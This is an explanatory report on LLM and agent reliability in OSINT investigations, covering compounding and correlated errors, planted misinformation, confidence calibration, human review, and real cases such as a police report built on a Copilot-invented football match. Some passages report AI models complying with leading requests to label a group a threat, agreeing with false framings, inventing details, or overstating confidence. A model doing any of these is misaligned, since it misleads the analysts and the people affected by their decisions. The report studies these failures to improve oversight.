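A few small tests also focus specifically on OSINT. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues invented an organisation called the CtrlZ Society and wrote online traces for it, including a Reddit thread, a Telegram message, a news article and a domain registration. They gave these to eight chatbots, including Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, and asked for a full investigation.

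Many of the chatbots inferred that the society might be in Iceland, because it had registered its web address through a company based there. This is an ordinary kind of place error. People often use foreign registrars, many of them for privacy, so the registrar's location is almost no evidence of the customer's. When asked about possible mistakes, all the chatbots acknowledged that the inference might be wrong. They evidently knew enough to doubt it, but some still put it in the first report.

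The chatbots resisted some leading questions, finding no evidence of links to foreign intelligence services and rejecting the suggestion that the society was an extremist group. But when the researchers asked for a summary that called the society a credible and imminent threat, several wrote one. According to the paper's text, most refused, but its table lists five of the eight as having complied. A chatbot that would call the Dorvik building a clinic if asked neutrally might still write a paragraph on why it was a weapons store if an analyst asked for one.

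The researchers rated the chatbots "high", "medium" or "low" on some tasks and "yes", "no" or "partially" on others. They didn't count wrong claims, so the study has no error rate. It also covers only one invented organisation and uses old models. The chatbots' mistakes are still worth knowing about because they came from a complete investigation rather than a quiz.

### What a correct citation leaves open

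Citations make a report easier to check, but a report can have accurate citations and still be wrong. Suppose the Dorvik report cites the medical register for its claim that Dr. Maren runs a clinic at the damaged building. A checker who finds the entry in the register will approve the citation, but the claim is false if the clinic closed two years ago. In Allam's test, citation accuracy was four points higher than factual accuracy, which might reflect cases like this.

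A citation check therefore needs to establish whether the page supports the claim, and then whether whoever wrote the page could have known if the claim was true. The register might be good evidence that Dr. Maren once had a licence for the address but poor evidence that patients were inside on 10 March. Tests of citations usually cover the first question, because a grader can answer it by comparing two texts. The second requires knowing how and when the register was compiled.

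In the EBU and BBC's study, nearly a third of the news answers had a significant problem with sources, so the first check, for bad citations, is worth doing.

### How small errors add up

If each claim in a report is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a report makes 30 attributions and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. About 40% of such reports would have no errors, 37% would have one, and 23% would have two or more.

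| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 4%, as in Allam's test | 34% | 71% | 98% |
| 19%, as in Lin and colleagues' test | 88% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

For 90% of 30-claim reports to be free of errors, the model could make only about one error in 285 claims. All of the systems above make errors far more often than that. Many errors will be harmless, such as an outdated job title, but the calculation doesn't separate these from serious ones.

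Each attribution may depend on several steps. To connect the Dorvik building with its owner, an agent has to read the name in the caption correctly, choose the right Dorvik, find the right Ilya Maren and interpret the register entry correctly. If each step is right 95% of the time when the earlier ones were right, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95^4).

The least reliable step limits a report's accuracy the most. If three steps are each right 99% of the time but the choice between the two towns is right only 70% of the time, all four are right about 68% of the time. Perfecting the other three would raise this only to 70%. A team that wants better reports should therefore measure each step separately, and may find that a better place-name database helps more than a better model.

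A report is more likely to contain an error when it makes more attributions and when each attribution takes more steps. If a report makes 30 attributions, each requiring four steps that are each right 99% of the time, it has a 70% chance of containing at least one error. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since a later step can expose an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that finds no doctor called Maren in the southern Dorvik might go back and try the northern one.

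### When errors share a cause

Errors in real reports are rarely independent. Suppose again that each of 30 attributions has a 3% chance of being wrong, but that several share a source, and that a bad source makes all of its attributions wrong. Reports still average 0.9 errors, but more of them have no errors, and those with errors have more on average.

| Sources for the 30 attributions | Reports with an error | Average number of errors in those reports |
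|---|---|---|
| 30 separate sources | 60% | 1.5 |
| Three sources with ten attributions each | 9% | 10 |
| One source for everything | 3% | 30 |

When claims in a report share a source, faulty reports are less common but much worse. The errors are also consistent with one another. If an old directory wrongly lists Dr. Maren's clinic in the southern Dorvik, the address, telephone code and names of neighbouring streets will all fit together, and a reader who looks for contradictions won't find any.

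Clustered errors are easier to catch with outside evidence than isolated ones. If an analyst checks five random attributions out of 30, there is an 89% chance that the five include an error when ten of the 30 are wrong, but only a 17% chance when one is. This works only if the analyst doesn't check them against the same directory the errors came from.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong town in 5% of reports. It names the wrong person in 5% of the reports with the right town, but in 60% of those with the wrong town, because there it searches the wrong records. Both the town and the person will then be wrong in 3% of reports. If the two errors were unrelated and each occurred 5% of the time, both would occur in only 0.25%.

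Using a second run of the same model as a check causes a similar problem. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. That rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they miss exactly the same errors. The misses of two runs of one model are probably highly correlated, because the runs share the same training text and may follow the same misleading clue. Different models can also make the same mistake, like the two that treated two researchers called Kim as one person because the researchers shared many co-authors.

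### Three websites and one caption

An agent that misses circular reporting, and counts the three news sites in the Dorvik example as separate sources, will be far too confident.

Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance the strike happened, and that a source is four times as likely to report a strike that happened as one that didn't. One report raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports would raise them to 64:1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. If the three sites copied one caption, the probability is still 80%.

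An analyst can often recognise a copy because it repeats a misspelled name or adds nothing to the original. Copies are harder to recognise when they have been reworded, and a language model can reword a story in seconds. *EchoSpec* (2026) cites earlier work in which research agents treated paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources. Its own experiment adds such copies to a collection of 21 million passages that also contains the correct answer to each test question. A parallel version adds copies of the true claim instead, to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the claim being false.

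Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* reports that nine open models easily spotted an isolated lie, but their average accuracy fell by 22 points when several fake pages repeated the same falsehood around one real source. The fake pages never fooled two of the models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8. If those two lost no accuracy, the other seven lost about 28 points on average. Daily News doesn't give the number of questions or fake pages, and credits the benchmark only to "a developer", so the 22-point figure is a rough indication at best.

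A single prominent false article can make a model's answers much less accurate. *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on small artificial versions of the internet in which one plausible false article came first in the search results. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, although only about one article in thousands was false. The model didn't search any harder and remained confident.

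This seems to conflict with EchoNet's finding that models easily spot isolated lies. The models were different, and the false article's position at the top of the results may have mattered. EchoNet also tests how models choose between what they already know and what they find, so its models could sometimes reject a fake page from memory. Memory probably helps less on an artificial internet. That makes the test more like researching a strike that happened this morning, which no model has learned about.

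### Planted material and a polluted memory

People who plant false information can exploit both weaknesses by publishing many copies and getting one of them near the top of the search results. Sometimes a single website is enough, as when a newly registered one led Grok to call the Bondi Beach hero "Edward Crabtree".

Experts can also mistake fake reports for real ones. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes to be true about as often as they did genuine reports. Ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a current model would presumably write more convincing fakes.

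Open-source communities also spread false material that isn't aimed at any particular agent. Another study in the review covered 1.96 million tweets from 48 professional OSINT communities, many of them about the war in Ukraine, and classified about 9% as misinformation. An agent that accurately repeated random posts from those communities would still be wrong about 9% of the time. If it also independently invented 4% of its claims, it would be wrong almost 13% of the time. Nobody has measured the two effects together, and all the agents in the review were tested only on material that their developers assumed to be genuine.

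Circular reporting can even occur inside a pipeline. One system in the review, from Tsinghua University, stores the people, organisations and places it extracts in a database and checks its drafts against them. Its developers published no accuracy figures. The check could catch an error that contradicts earlier findings, but if the system stored the wrong Dorvik on Monday, a draft that repeated the mistake on Tuesday would pass. An analyst might then see a town that appears in two reports and has passed an automatic check, even though the only evidence for it is still the caption on the video.

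## Can confidence scores and human review catch the errors?

Confidence scores and human review both catch some errors, but they often miss the ones that look well supported. In a 2026 test, six leading models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence score of at least 80%. In another experiment, people who read a model's explanation of each answer rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers, while people who read passages from the source rejected about 80%.

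### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and calculate the share of each group that is correct. They plot these shares against confidence to get a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated model.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured this for agents that answered 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents. The folder also held irrelevant files, and most questions required several linked look-ups. Each agent tried every question three times.

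| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1 of 6 right | No answers |
| 60–79% | 5 of 5 right | 0 of 2 right |
| 80–89% | 17 of 26 right (65%) | 1 of 3 right |
| 90–100% | 72 of 81 right (89%) | 96 of 118 right (81%) |

In the bottom row, Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 94%, close to its accuracy, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged 98%. Most of the other rows have too few answers to mean much. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Fable 5's confidence was far more useful for deciding what to check. An analyst who rechecked only the answers with confidence below 90% would recheck 37 of Fable 5's answers and find 14 of its 23 errors. The same rule would find only four of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 errors, because its stated confidence was rarely below 90%.

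The 72% figure for all six models also comes from this test, and it depends on how the answers were marked. The marking program rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Under a provisional re-marking, the figure fell to about 50%, which would still leave about half the errors above a confidence cut-off of 80%.

Older web agents were much more overconfident. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested two models on questions that require long web searches. Of the answers stated at 90–94% confidence, the better model got only 53% right. Confidence was still useful for ranking answers, because almost no answer below 70% confidence was right, and answers above 95% were more than twice as accurate as the average. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate but could help to rank their answers. An analyst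 can therefore use confidence scores to decide what to check first, but shouldn't copy "95%" into a report, where it would mean "almost certain" under the written standards for likelihood.

Web search can make calibration worse even as it improves accuracy. In tests from August 2026, *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four models' answers to 783 factual questions with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 to 17 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 73% to 87% and the gap grew from 8 to 21 points. Overconfidence, which Kale blames, can't be the whole explanation. A model that is right 91% of the time would have a gap of only 9 points if its confidence were always 100%, so GPT-5 must also have been underconfident about some answers, unless the 17-point figure covers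 only some of the questions.

Newer models' confidence scores aren't always more accurate, either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where 0 is perfect and a constant confidence of 50% gets 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.10, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37, worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

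### Confidence about places

Investigators often start with a claimed location. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested five models on such claims. They showed the models street-level photos from 30 cities and asked whether the camera had been within 150 metres of a named place. In the false claims, the named place was between 150 metres and 6 km away.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False acceptances stated at 80% confidence or more |
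|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 35% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 13% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70% | 44% | Nearly all |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 61% | 65% |

Only Claude Opus 5 gave low enough confidence scores to the false claims it accepted for a cut-off to remove most of them. But it also rejected more than half of the true claims. If half of all claims were true, 78% of the claims it accepted would be true, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is a small gain in precision for a large loss of recall.

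Gemini accepted far more false claims when the named place was close to the true location. Its published scores imply that it accepted nearly 80% of them at 150 to 300 metres and still about 20% at 3 to 6 km. If a caption misidentified the damaged building in Dorvik as a clinic two streets away, the model would probably confirm it.

*From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that, for open-ended location guesses, GPT-4.1 and o3 generally guessed better when their confidence was higher, but models with higher confidence did not generally guess better than other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was the highest and o3's the lowest. A team that sets a confidence cut-off for one model would have to reset it when switching to another.

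Confidence scores will also miss errors that are already in the source. An outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, contains nothing that would lower a model's confidence in its answer. Neither does a planted page that names the wrong person, if the model finds nothing else.

### When models agree

An analyst can ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on very hard multiple-choice science questions, with 50 answers to each. In 77% of cases, at least four-fifths of GPT-4.1's answers were identical, but its most common answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was consistent less often, and its consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time. Both models are old, and questions about simple facts would produce fewer errors. But if a model picks the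 southern Dorvik because more web pages mention it, it may well give the same answer all 50 times.

Asking several different models sounds safer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, which is also the central step in checking a citation. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

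n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, n is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, but nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Many of the statements also divided the human judges, so the panel would probably do better on clear-cut claims.

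*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

Using more capable models doesn't remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. Combinations of models rarely beat the best single model, but a mix of equally good models with different weaknesses did better than combinations whose errors overlapped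 more.

How much models' errors overlap is less certain for document searches. The errors of Sánchez's six models had an average correlation of 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 under the provisional re-marking. Much of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where two wrong models can easily pick the same option by chance. Two agents searching freely for a person would rarely give the same wrong name by chance, but they could if both found the same false article.

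A second person is probably a more independent check than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### When a second model checks the first

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims. Both models accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time. Of all the claims that both accepted, up to 37% were false. The rate at which both accept a false claim is

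p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With no correlation, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%.

A more accurate checker can reduce shared errors more than one from a different model family. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the invented example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts 10% of false claims instead of 20% reduces them to 6.3%.

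Analysts can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "the clinic is north of the river" and "the clinic is south of the river". If both models answer yes to both claims, both are wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test. The method can't detect the error if both models consistently put the clinic on the wrong side.

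Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. For example, the answer to one prompt placed the Sicilian harbour in Lebanon, and the answer to another placed it in Crete.

### Going back to the evidence

Another safeguard is to require a link and an exact passage for every claim. A simple program can then check that the passage is on the page, which would catch made-up quotations. It wouldn't catch errors that come from relying on real text, such as an entry in an old medical register or an accurate passage about the other Ilya Maren.

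The link also has to lead to something the reader can open. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which may be only a model's assertion, from a "receipt", which lets someone else find the supporting text in a stored file. Sánchez saw the need for receipts while preparing the paper with Fable 5, which copied tables of results accurately but added three false or unsupported statements about how the study worked, in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the files. One incident can't establish an error rate, but it shows that checking only the numbers can miss errors. Sánchez didn't test whether receipts reduce errors.

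Changing how the system searches has improved accuracy. Kale asked the four models 288 questions whose answers had recently changed, such as who now holds a certain post. The models got 61% to 71% right using their built-in search, and 85% to 91% right when a simple program always ran a Google search and gave them a summary of the top two results. The two set-ups used different search systems, so it isn't clear which change helped. The questions were also about well-documented facts, whereas a search for a small clinic might return nothing useful.

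Asking a model to think harder about the same picture helped much less. In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang gave models a photo with a true but rough hint about its location. When the photo contained few clues, the typical answer was about as far from the right spot as the hint. Warning the models that the hint might be inaccurate raised the share of answers within 1 km by four percentage points for photos with clear clues, but made no real difference for the others. Three of the models also filled in a checklist of signs, plants, buildings and terrain before answering. The checklist organised what the models had already seen without adding evidence, and it produced no reliable gain.

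A true reverse image search does add evidence, as staff at the human rights group WITNESS point out in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. Grok said that a photo of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles came from Afghanistan in 2021. An image search would have found the newspaper that published it. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run such searches in the Tow Center's photo test, but it is hard to estimate how much they helped because GPT-5 differed from the other chatbots in many other ways.

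Comparing pictures taken on different dates can catch errors that aren't visible in a single picture. WITNESS staff edited a photo of a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, to make the building look intact and added a timestamp from three months after the fire. Gemini used the shadows and street activity to support the false time. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. An analyst who compared the photo with a dated one from after the fire would have seen the conflict immediately. The same check would work for the satellite images of the school in Minab.

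Software can also compare the shadows in a photo with the sun's position at the claimed time and place. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 system that flagged 91.5% of falsified photos this way. That figure doesn't measure how many genuine photos the system flagged by mistake. Like the shadow check on the Dorvik video, the method can miss a false date.

### What human reviewers accept

According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, causes two kinds of error. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst might accept a false match between two people called Ilya Maren, or never learn that the agent had skipped a photo of trucks outside the clinic. A reviewer who sees only the agent's findings is unlikely to notice that the photo is missing.

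The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The form of the supporting evidence can matter even more. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly taken from short science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The rejection rates here are approximate because they are derived from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

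| What reviewers saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

This difference doesn't show in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% for every group. Reviewers with explanations scored well because they accepted nearly every answer and most answers were right. They were just as confident as the others. At these rates, if a report contained six wrong claims, reviewers with paragraphs would miss about one and reviewers with explanations would miss three or four.

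The experiment was somewhat biased against explanations, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants to expect an assessment of whether the answer was correct. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might mislead people less. The participants were not analysts, and professionals who know their sources may be harder to persuade. People did best with the full article when an answer combined several facts, so an analyst who has to establish what a building was used for would probably need the full document too.

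Some designs reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. This suggests that agencies should show analysts the evidence before the model's summary. ICE's tip line does the reverse. *Trusting the Tool* also notes that explanations can reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. For example, once a model has suggested a street, an analyst can easily check that a water tower lines up with a church.

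A person and a model can also catch different errors. While building their photo collection, Zhang and Wang had a human and a model screen 429 images separately. Nine had GPS coordinates printed in the frame, which would have given away the answer. The model flagged six of these, and the human excluded eight, one of them only because of the model's flag. The human also removed 65 images that the model had accepted, often because nothing in them identified a place. Nine images are far too few to measure a benefit, but the reviewers complemented each other because they judged separately and looked for different things. A reviewer who only approves a model's findings loses the benefit of a separate judgment and a different focus.

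### Can someone else repeat the result?

Open-source investigators expect others to be able to repeat their steps and reach the same finding. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, argue that language models undermine this because their answers vary with the wording and language of the question, when it is asked, and software updates that users can't see. When the staff asked Gemini a neutral question about a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, it identified the photo correctly. When they said they had read that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and added invented details. Two investigators could therefore give the same model the same photo and report different cities, depending on how they phrased the question.

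Practitioners who use models reply that a model's answer can serve as a lead even though it isn't evidence. *AI Tools in OSINT*, from the training company The OSINTion, recommends using models to sort large collections, draft translations and suggest where to look next. The analyst must then confirm every name, date and place against a primary source and record what the model did. In the Reuters Institute article, the open-source analyst Tal Hagin similarly distinguishes tools that add to human reasoning from tools that replace it.

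Human judgment isn't fully repeatable either. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers struggled to explain exactly how they reached a verdict, and some mentioned gut feeling. When pressed, they pointed to evidence, and one said that colleagues review each verdict together to reduce bias. A reader can inspect that evidence, whereas a model's account of its own reasoning may describe steps it never took.

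The reply is convincing when an analyst can confirm the finding separately. If a model suggests a street in northern Dorvik, and the tower, church and chimney line up there, anyone can repeat that test, so it doesn't matter whether the suggestion came from a model, a colleague or a lucky guess.

Human review is less likely to catch what the model leaves out. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 posts and passes 50 to an analyst, who confirms each one properly. If the agent dropped the only post that said a clinic had closed, others could repeat every step the analyst took and the finding would still be wrong. Saving the prompt, model version and date would let others see how the agent made its selection, but they might not get the same 50 posts from a later version. Saving all 10,000 posts, and having a person read a random sample of the ones the agent rejected, would let them look for what it missed.

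## How much error can a decision bear?

The amount of error a decision can bear depends on how much worse it is to act on a wrong finding than to ignore a right one. A post with a 2% chance of being useful may be worth reading. A commander who is 95% sure that a building is a weapons store may still need more certainty before striking it. The best official evidence on real decisions comes from Britain. A police force there included a football match invented by AI in the intelligence it gave to a safety committee. In a trial of AI summaries for asylum cases, specialists removed 9% of the summaries before caseworkers could use them.

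### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a finding is right. Acting on a wrong finding costs W, failing to act on a right one costs M, and correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)W, and the expected cost of not acting is pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which means

p > W/(W + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, W and M, so nobody has to put a number on either one. If W is twenty times M, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

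The formula also works backwards. A commander who would strike the Dorvik building at 95% is treating the destruction of a working clinic as no worse than leaving 20 weapons stores alone. Anyone who disagrees with that needs a higher threshold. The ratios in this table are invented:

| Decision | Acting wrongly | Failing to act | W/M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a post on an analyst's reading list | Wastes a minute | Misses a lead | 1/50 | 2% |
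| Refusing a visa | Costs an innocent person a job or a degree | Admits someone dangerous | 5 | 83% |
| Striking a building | Kills civilians | Leaves a weapons store standing | 100 | 99% |

People will disagree about these ratios, especially for visas. An official who thinks admitting one dangerous person is four times as bad as refusing one innocent person would refuse anyone whose chance of being dangerous was above 20%. The applicant's lawyer might reverse the ratio, which would raise the threshold to 80%. If the chance is 60%, they will reach opposite decisions, and measuring the model more accurately won't resolve their disagreement.

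The harm from failing to act also depends on how long the decision can wait. A weapons store will probably still be there tomorrow, so another day of checking does little harm, whereas a missile launcher may fire within the hour. The threshold for acting should therefore usually be higher for fixed targets than for mobile ones.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to make all three decisions, partly because it doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 buildings with 95% accuracy. One wrongly labels 50 civilian buildings as military, and the other misses 50 military ones. If W is 100 times M, the first model's errors do 100 times as much harm as the second's.

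Accuracy is also an average, so it can differ from p, the chance that this particular finding is right. Most matches can be wrong even when the model is usually right, as in the search for whoever posted the Dorvik video. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for p, because models are often overconfident.

An analyst can often check further before deciding, so the threshold applies after the worthwhile checks are done. Suppose W is twenty times M and a finding is 96% likely to be right. Acting is the better choice under the formula, with an expected cost of 0.8M, but a check that would settle the matter is still worthwhile if it costs less than that.

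### What an appeal changes

A wrong decision does less harm if someone can reverse it. In the visa example, W is 5 and M is 1. Suppose appeals correct 60% of wrong refusals, and the delay does each of those applicants a harm of 2. The average harm from a wrong refusal is then 3.2 (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2), and the threshold falls from 83% to 76%. If appeals correct only 10% of wrong refusals, the threshold falls only to about 82%.

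So a right of appeal justifies a lower standard only if people can use it. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. Applicants also need to know what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody tells them that a model summarised their interview.

An appeal also corrects only one decision, and a tool may repeat the error in the next case unless someone reports it back. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, had been unable to send its asylum units data on appeal outcomes since changing computer systems, though some units had found workarounds.

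Nobody can reverse a strike, but a reading list is easy to correct if someone has saved the posts that the model ranked low.

### A football match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, a Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham recommended that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on November 6. The group advises the city council on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had planned for the supporters to attend. The force changed its position after speaking to Dutch police and reading official reports about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

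After heavy public criticism, the group met again on October 24 to reconsider. The police wrote in their report for this meeting that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. Cooke (2026) confirmed in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that there had been no such match. An interviewee told Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

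According to The Jewish Chronicle, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Checking a fixture list would have revealed the error in a minute. Mann also said he would have expected the force to ask London's police how the Maccabi supporters had behaved at the supposed match. Asking would also have revealed that the match never took place.

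The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it appeared in writing eight days after the ban. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) said in August 2026 that the October 24 briefing "underpinned" the ban, but the briefing can only have supported the decision to keep it.

Other AI-generated claims did reach the group before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. A police commander's letter of October 10 contained material from an AI search. The letter said, among other things, that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had been directed at Muslim communities. The committee doesn't specify which of the letter's claims came from the search.

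Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on October 16, but thought the commanders would have had those errors in mind. AI may therefore have contributed to the original ban, but it is impossible to say how much.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the October 24 report, including these:

| Police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
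| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traces only the invented match to Copilot. Dutch police said they had told the force that 5,000 officers were deployed for an Israeli match in Paris, so someone may have applied the Paris figure to Amsterdam. The chief constable later called the number a "professional assumption". The claim about the river is an error about people, because it described the victim's side as the attackers.

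The force also made several mistakes that had nothing to do with AI. An officer threw away the handwritten notes of the call with Dutch police, and nobody had recorded the call. The force didn't consult police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. Some material in the report didn't go through the force's intelligence unit. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the assessment. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the police also played down threats to the Maccabi supporters from people in Birmingham.

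The force didn't tell MPs where the invented match had come from until January 12, 2026. In December, the chief constable blamed "social media scraping". On January 6, he blamed a Google search and said that the force didn't use AI. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence. A note of the source beside each claim would have shown immediately where the match came from.

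The ban might well have happened without Copilot. The police had credible intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves", and Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk. Without the invented match, the report would still have contained seven other inaccuracies.

The second meeting gave the group a chance to reverse the ban. But the group relied on the same police force for its evidence, and the new report was less accurate than the briefing it replaced. The committee said the group should have challenged the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

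By August 2026 the IOPC was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It hasn't yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. In two eight-week trials in 2024, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript.

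Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left something out. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of the decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. This result applies only to summaries that passed the specialists' check, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the other 9% might have done. The 23 minutes don't seem to include the specialists' time.

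Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey that the Home Office used. Six of them (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. The designers wanted to keep the trial simple, so the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

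The Home Office acknowledged that the trials were small, relied on what caseworkers reported about themselves and took place in units that might not be typical. It recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

It also tested a tool that searches and summarises official information about asylum seekers' home countries. Caseworkers logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it, and the tool saved 37 minutes per case. In a survey of 39 users, 79% were confident that its answers were accurate and 5% were not.

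The summary tool was available to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The group says that both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about them. When MPs asked about error rates that month, a minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), cited the 9% from the trial.

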